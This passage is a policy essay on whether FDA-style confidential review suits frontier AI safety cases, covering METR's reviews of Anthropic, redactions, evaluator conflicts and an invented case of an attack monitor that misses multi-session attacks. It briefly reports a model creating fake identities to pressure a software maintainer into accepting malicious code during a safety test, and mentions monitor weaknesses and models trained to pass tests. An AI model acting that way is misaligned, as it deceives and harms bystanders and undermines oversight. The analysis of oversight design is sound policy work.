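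A law would help because it can force officials to leave a record, which makes unequal treatment easier to prove. But the FDA's recent history suggests a law would not be enough. The agency has had a statute, written standards and career reviewers for decades, and Richard Pazdur still left its drug centre because he thought politics had begun to affect scientific decisions.

### Protecting the largest companies

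*Out of Control* predicts that large firms would cope with approval because they can pay for lawyers and survive delays, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers could not. The AI Now Institute, which is much more sympathetic to the FDA, agrees that the agency's hurdles have reduced competition among drug companies.

Supporters reply that the rules would apply to very few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, and Salvador expects the number of regulated models to stay small because dangerous capabilities require so much investment. Carpenter and Ezell are less sure, because better algorithms could make powerful models cheaper and a small organisation can alter a model that someone else has trained. An exemption based on size might then exempt some of the models that matter.

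The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer. Castro points out that people could still download models released abroad, so US companies would bear the cost without the public gaining much safety. Carpenter and Ezell also think shared international rules would matter far more for AI than they do for medicine. Castro and *Out of Control* also object on legal grounds that approving AI models in advance is too close to approving speech. AI Now lists possible free speech challenges as an unresolved question, and Sexton's memo does not address them.

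### Private reviewers

Some people who dislike a government gatekeeper would have private reviewers assess frontier AI. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, welcomed the FRONTIER Act and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers", in comments carried by Capitol Releases. He argued that AI moves too fast for fixed rules. Another model is a single industry body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US stockbrokers under government supervision. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills use separate auditors instead.

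Sexton sees the appeal of private auditors, who could work faster and be harder for the White House to control. But the companies they audit would pay them, so they might approve too readily, and they would find it harder to get classified information. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent because there are so few labs.

Private review could also leave the public with less access to records than it has at the FDA. The Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, so it would generally not reach an auditor's files unless the government obtained them. A law that relied on private auditors would need to specify which findings they must send to the regulator and which the regulator must publish.

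## Would the FDA's confidential review suit AI safety cases?

Some of the FDA's confidential review would suit AI safety cases. A regulator of frontier AI would need the complete file from a developer, including the tests that went badly, as the FDA gets from a drug company. Keeping pending applications secret is harder to justify, because the FDA's reasons for secrecy apply to only part of a safety case. Copying its rule could also leave the public knowing less about frontier models than it does today.

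### The product

A drug's molecule stays the same between its trials and its use, so evidence about it stays relevant for as long as people take the drug. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA can pool evidence from thousands of patients because they all took the same product. Developers and customers keep changing AI models after release, so a test result from one setting may not hold in another.

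The FDA releases much of its evidence late. Outsiders' findings from the antidepressant files were still useful years after approval because doctors were still prescribing the drugs. A safety case released that late would usually describe a model that nobody uses any more.

On the other hand, developers reuse their arguments, so an old safety case can still matter. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined one such argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe, and that the same conclusion covered future models within a stated scope. A mistake in that argument could therefore carry over to later models.

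High-risk devices are a closer match for frontier AI than drugs are, because their makers change them constantly. The FDA approves far more supplements than new devices. An AI regulator could likewise approve one full safety case and then require a supplement for any change that might undermine it. Deciding which changes meet that test would be the hard part.

### The evidence

Outsiders can comment on many of the standards that the FDA applies in private, including its definition of a well-controlled study. People who never see a company's file therefore know roughly what reviewers check it against.

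AI has no comparable standards. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She works at METR but was giving her own views. Companies report how their models score on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to pass. Unlike drugs, AI models can also learn what a test will measure, since, as Carpenter and Ezell note, test questions can leak into a model's training data.

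Developers' arguments can also have more ordinary flaws, such as weak evidence. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk.

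Drug evidence can be less solid than the comparison suggests. Estimates of rosiglitazone's heart risk depended on how researchers combined the trials. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the FDA now approves most or all new drugs in some fields on substitute measures, such as whether a tumour shrinks, because these show results sooner than survival does. The FDA judges such evidence confidentially, and an AI regulator could do the same.

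But when the methods are in dispute, choosing a method is a large part of the decision. An AI regulator with no agreed standards would set them one application at a time and without public comment, as the FDA did with Vanda's jet lag drug. Outside readers may also think of dangers that the company and the regulator have missed. Carpenter and Ezell note that the stress tests run before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a steep enough fall in house prices.

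### Who bears the risk

A patient who takes a new drug gets both the benefit and the side effects. A doctor has prescribed it, the label lists the known risks, and the patient can refuse it. Carpenter and Ezell think the FDA's system depends partly on these arrangements and the threat of lawsuits, because they govern how people use a drug after approval. They say the equivalent institutions for AI are still in their early stages.

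A frontier model can harm people who never chose to use it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a report of one case. According to Anthropic, its model Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during a test run by the British government's AI Security Institute and used them to pressure the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. Even so, the model involved a bystander in a safety test, whereas participants in a drug trial have to consent first.

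For this reason, a reactor licence or a pollution permit may be a better model than a drug approval for deciding who can take part. Those decisions also put risk on people who get little of the benefit, and US law lets them take part.

Medical products and AI models can both affect people who don't use them, though to different degrees. Vaccination, for example, also affects people who are not vaccinated, and the FDA licenses vaccines without a public comment period. Delaying a model can also harm bystanders, for example if it would have helped hospitals find and fix flaws in their software. But a regulator that weighs one group's benefit against another group's risk has more reason to hear from both groups.

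### Reviewers and workload

CAISI, the US government body that evaluates models, has a budget of $15 million a year, while the FDA has thousands of staff working on drug review alone. An AI regulator would receive fewer applications than the FDA, because only about five companies develop frontier models. If each sought approval for four models a year, the regulator would receive 20 safety cases. CAISI's present budget would allow $750,000 for each, less than a quarter of what the FDA spent to release the file on one COVID-19 vaccine.

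The best indication of how long a review might take is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. That is about half a year of work for one person, on one question at one company. A safety case would raise several such questions, including whether the model could help criminals and whether its safeguards work.

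Eleven weeks falls within the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei has suggested. A regulator with enough staff could finish in that time by examining several questions at once. CAISI could not do this for 20 models a year on its present budget.

Closed review saves a small agency work, because staff do not have to prepare public documents, organise hearings or answer comments. But a small agency is also more likely to miss something, so outside readers are more useful to it. Developers could do some of the work of publication by preparing the public version of the safety case, as drug companies do in Europe.

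### Experts without conflicts

Few people understand frontier models well enough to judge a safety case, and many of those who do have worked for the companies or know people who have. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR staff would probably have to step aside under the standard for financial auditors.

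Bot Mutiny also reports that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. METR has been more open about its social ties than the FDA, which does not publish its decisions on similar ties among its advisers.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

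A government regulator with legal powers would not have that problem. It would still have to recruit from the same small pool, and in a closed review nobody else could check whether its reviewers had been too lenient. It could widen the pool by asking statisticians, computer security experts and people who have reviewed safety cases for nuclear plants to judge the parts they understand. Cotra also wants scientists from outside the industry to take part, because they would be harmed if humanity lost control of AI but have much less to gain from faster development than company employees. These scientists could contribute only if they were allowed to read the evidence.

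### What METR could see and publish

METR's assessment comes closest to an independent review of confidential evidence on a frontier developer. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided METR with data on the training of its models, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

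Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

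METR also had evidence that it couldn't publish, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving and details of what might slow its research down. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

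Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Associated Press reporting quoted by Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR's most useful disclosure was that Anthropic had left an important doubt out of the public version of its August 2026 risk report. In that version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its best estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible despite the omission. Drug companies did something similar, on a larger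 scale, when they left most of the FDA's reasons out of their press releases.

METR also disagreed with part of the conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders could not have learned this from the public report, because METR relied partly on the private one.

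Publication terms vary from one review to the next. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review was short and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so the company may have had less to protect.

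An evaluator who checks only a report's redactions can miss what the company left out. Anthropic's February report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests and a survey. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to exclude that material.

Gyges wrote in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR answered part of this criticism in its November assessment by publishing conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic and openly describing the limits on what it could say. But the criticism about authority still applies. Partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving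 its models.

The FDA can refuse an incomplete application and overrule a company on redactions, unless a court stops it. An AI regulator should have both powers. Some people want Congress to use its own powers now. Mowshowitz, for example, supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic and suggests that Congress read METR's full report.

### Which reasons for secrecy carry over

The case for confidentiality at the FDA rests mostly on protecting investment, which is also a reason to keep AI developers' information confidential. The reason may be stronger for AI developers, because they rely heavily on keeping their methods secret, while the law protects new drugs from copies for years. But AI developers' secrets may lose their value sooner if models last only 10 to 15 months. A regulator could therefore protect them for a fixed period, rather than indefinitely as the FDA protects manufacturing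 methods.

Anthropic also defends confidentiality because some information could help malicious actors. The FDA seldom faces this problem, because knowing how a trial went wrong does not usually help anyone hurt patients. The risk of helping malicious actors is a good reason to withhold details such as the wording that gets past a model's safeguards, but a poor reason to withhold the fact that someone got past them.

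The claim that disclosure would speed up rival developers is harder to assess. People who think AI is advancing too quickly have a safety reason to accept redactions made on these grounds, but those redactions also protect the company's lead. Outsiders can't easily verify the company's motive, so the company alone should not decide what to redact.

Rivals can also improve safety by sharing information. Cotra says researchers at AI companies read each other's published reports to learn how to train and monitor models, but find too little detail in them. She thinks companies mostly learn about each other's work through publication, because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult. The argument for publishing failed drug trials is similar.

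The candour argument applies more to interviews than to test results. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, and some of them might have said less if they had expected their words to be published. A law can require companies to hand over test results, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that developers may never write down some relevant information, such as details of internal testing, so the regulator would also need rules on record-keeping.

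The table divides a safety case into parts that need different treatment. The last column is a suggestion, and no current law follows it.

| Part of the safety case | Main reason to withhold it | Similar reason at the FDA? | Who could see it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods and use of computing power | Rivals could copy them | Yes, for manufacturing methods | The regulator at once, the public after a fixed period |
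| Weaknesses in security or monitoring | Thieves and attackers could exploit them | Rarely | The regulator at once, the public after repair |
| Details that would help someone misuse the model | Criminals could use them | Rarely | A small group of reviewers, perhaps permanently |
| Test questions still in use | Developers could train models to pass | No | The regulator at once, the public when the test is retired |
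| Claims, assumptions, test designs, main results and objections | The developer may prefer privacy | The FDA withholds most of these until approval | The public before the decision |

One case shows how disclosure after repair could work. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they published their findings about the system as it existed up to 21 July, and that OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws that affected its working systems. METR has not verified the repairs, but a regulator could check such repairs before findings were published.

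The public and confidential parts of a safety case are not always easy to separate. METR says that some of Anthropic's redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what the company wanted to protect. In such cases, the regulator could publish its conclusion and how confident it is, and say that confidential information supports the conclusion. It should also reject any public version that sounds more certain than the private one.

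### Would the public know less than it does now?

The public would know less before a decision if developers stopped publishing what they now publish voluntarily. Anthropic releases risk reports with some material removed, and METR publishes its disagreements with those reports. METR's assessment covered models that Anthropic had not released, and Mowshowitz reports that including those models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Under the FDA's rule, a regulator would not confirm that an application for such a model existed.

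A confidentiality rule like the FDA's would bind the regulator and not the developers, who could go on publishing. They would probably publish less, because they could point to the government's approval as proof of safety. Outside evaluators' work might also go into a confidential file instead of onto a website. Nobody can test this prediction before such a law exists. Legislators could guard against the loss of public information by keeping the transparency duties that states such as California already impose.

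The present arrangement also has serious gaps. It depends on companies' cooperation, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. The Trump administration has also refused to publish its AI security framework, despite a request from organisations on the left and right. A law like the FDA's would apply to every frontier developer and would at least produce written reviews after approval, so the public could end up knowing more about any developers that publish little.

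Confidentiality would do the most harm when the regulator rejected a model. If the regulator kept its rejection letter secret, the developer could describe the decision however it liked. It might also go on using the model internally, and the public would have no official account of why the regulator thought it unsafe.

### One safety case under four designs

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer called Larkfield wants to release a model that can run a company's computer systems for days at a time. Larkfield argues in its safety case that criminals will rarely succeed in using the model for break-ins, because a second program monitors the model's work and stops attacks. Larkfield staged 1,000 attacks, and the monitor stopped 970.

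The safety case is flawed because Larkfield tested its monitor only on attacks that began and ended in one session, and the monitor stops only 60 percent of attacks spread over several sessions. The regulator's staff miss this. An outside specialist who read how Larkfield designed its tests would notice within three weeks, and Larkfield would then need 30 days to repair the monitor. Once the model is on sale, criminals make 200 attempts a month, all spread over several sessions. Larkfield predicts from its figures that 6 of these will succeed each month, but 80 do.

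In each design the regulator decides on day 90. The table shows what happens if it approves the model without noticing the flaw on its own.

| Design | What outsiders see, and when | Who can object before release | Attacks that succeed before the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed review | Nothing until day 90, then the regulator's reviews by day 120 | Only Larkfield | About 216 |
| Expert panel and open hearing | A summary of the case on day 39, and the hearing on day 60 | Anyone | None, if the regulator accepts the objection |
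| Closed review with published refusals | The same as closed review, plus a letter if the regulator refuses | Only Larkfield | About 216 |
| Public summary and petitions | A summary of the case on day 90 | Only Larkfield, but anyone can petition for 30 days afterwards | About 136 |

The closed-review scenario uses the FDA's rules for a drug with a new active ingredient. The specialist reads the regulator's reviews on day 120 and reports the flaw on day 141. Larkfield finishes the repair on day 171, when the model has been on sale for 81 days. By then about 216 attacks have succeeded, compared with the 16 or so that the safety case predicted. If Larkfield waits for the regulator to answer a formal petition, and the answer takes 180 days, the FDA's usual limit, the total reaches about 700. If the regulator instead mistakenly rejects a sound model, only Larkfield knows enough to object.

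The compulsory panel and three weeks' notice in the panel design are hypothetical. The FDA can skip a committee, and it usually gives the public only two business days with the documents. Three weeks would let the specialist explain the flaw at the hearing on day 60, and Larkfield could repair the monitor by day 90. If the notice were only two days, the specialist would not finish until after the hearing and could only write to the regulator. The panel could meet in closed session to discuss how the monitor works, as FDA committees can to discuss trade secrets.

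This design takes more time and money than the others, and finding a panel without ties to Larkfield or its rivals might delay the decision. The regulator could also overrule the panel's objection, as the FDA did with aducanumab. Then 80 attacks a month would succeed, but the public would know that the panel had warned about them. If the panel supported a model that the regulator refused, Larkfield would have independent support for its appeal.

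Publishing refusal letters makes no difference when the regulator approves the model, since there is no letter to publish, but it helps when the regulator's staff catch the flaw. Suppose they refuse the model on day 90 and publish the letter about three weeks later, after Larkfield has had a chance to object to publication. This example assumes a legal duty to publish on that schedule, which the FDA does not have. Another developer that tested its monitor in the same way could then correct its own safety case. The letter would also show criminals how to get past similar monitors on models already in use, so the regulator should hold back that detail until the developers have fixed them. If the refusal was a mistake, outside experts could read the reasons and say so.

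The last design follows the FDA's procedure for high-risk devices. The specialist reads the summary on day 90 and files a petition on day 111, within the 30-day limit. The FDA's rule against new information would not block the petition, because Larkfield's own file shows that every test attack took place within a single session. The repair is ready on day 141, after 51 days of sales. But the summary has to describe how Larkfield built its tests, because a statement that the monitor stopped 97 percent of attacks would not give the specialist grounds for a petition.

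A hypothetical change to the process would keep the model off the market until the 30 days had passed and the regulator had dealt with any serious petition. This would prevent attacks from succeeding before the repair, but every sound model would wait an extra 30 days, about a twelfth of the life of a model that lasts a year. Publishing the summary on day 60 would avoid most of that delay, but outsiders would then have to comment before they could read the regulator's reasoning.

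The calculation favors openness because it assumes that a capable specialist reads the documents immediately. Few people read the trial reports that European regulators released in the early years. If nobody read Larkfield's summary either, the flaw would last until someone noticed the break-ins. Only the panel design assigns people outside the regulator to look for the flaw.
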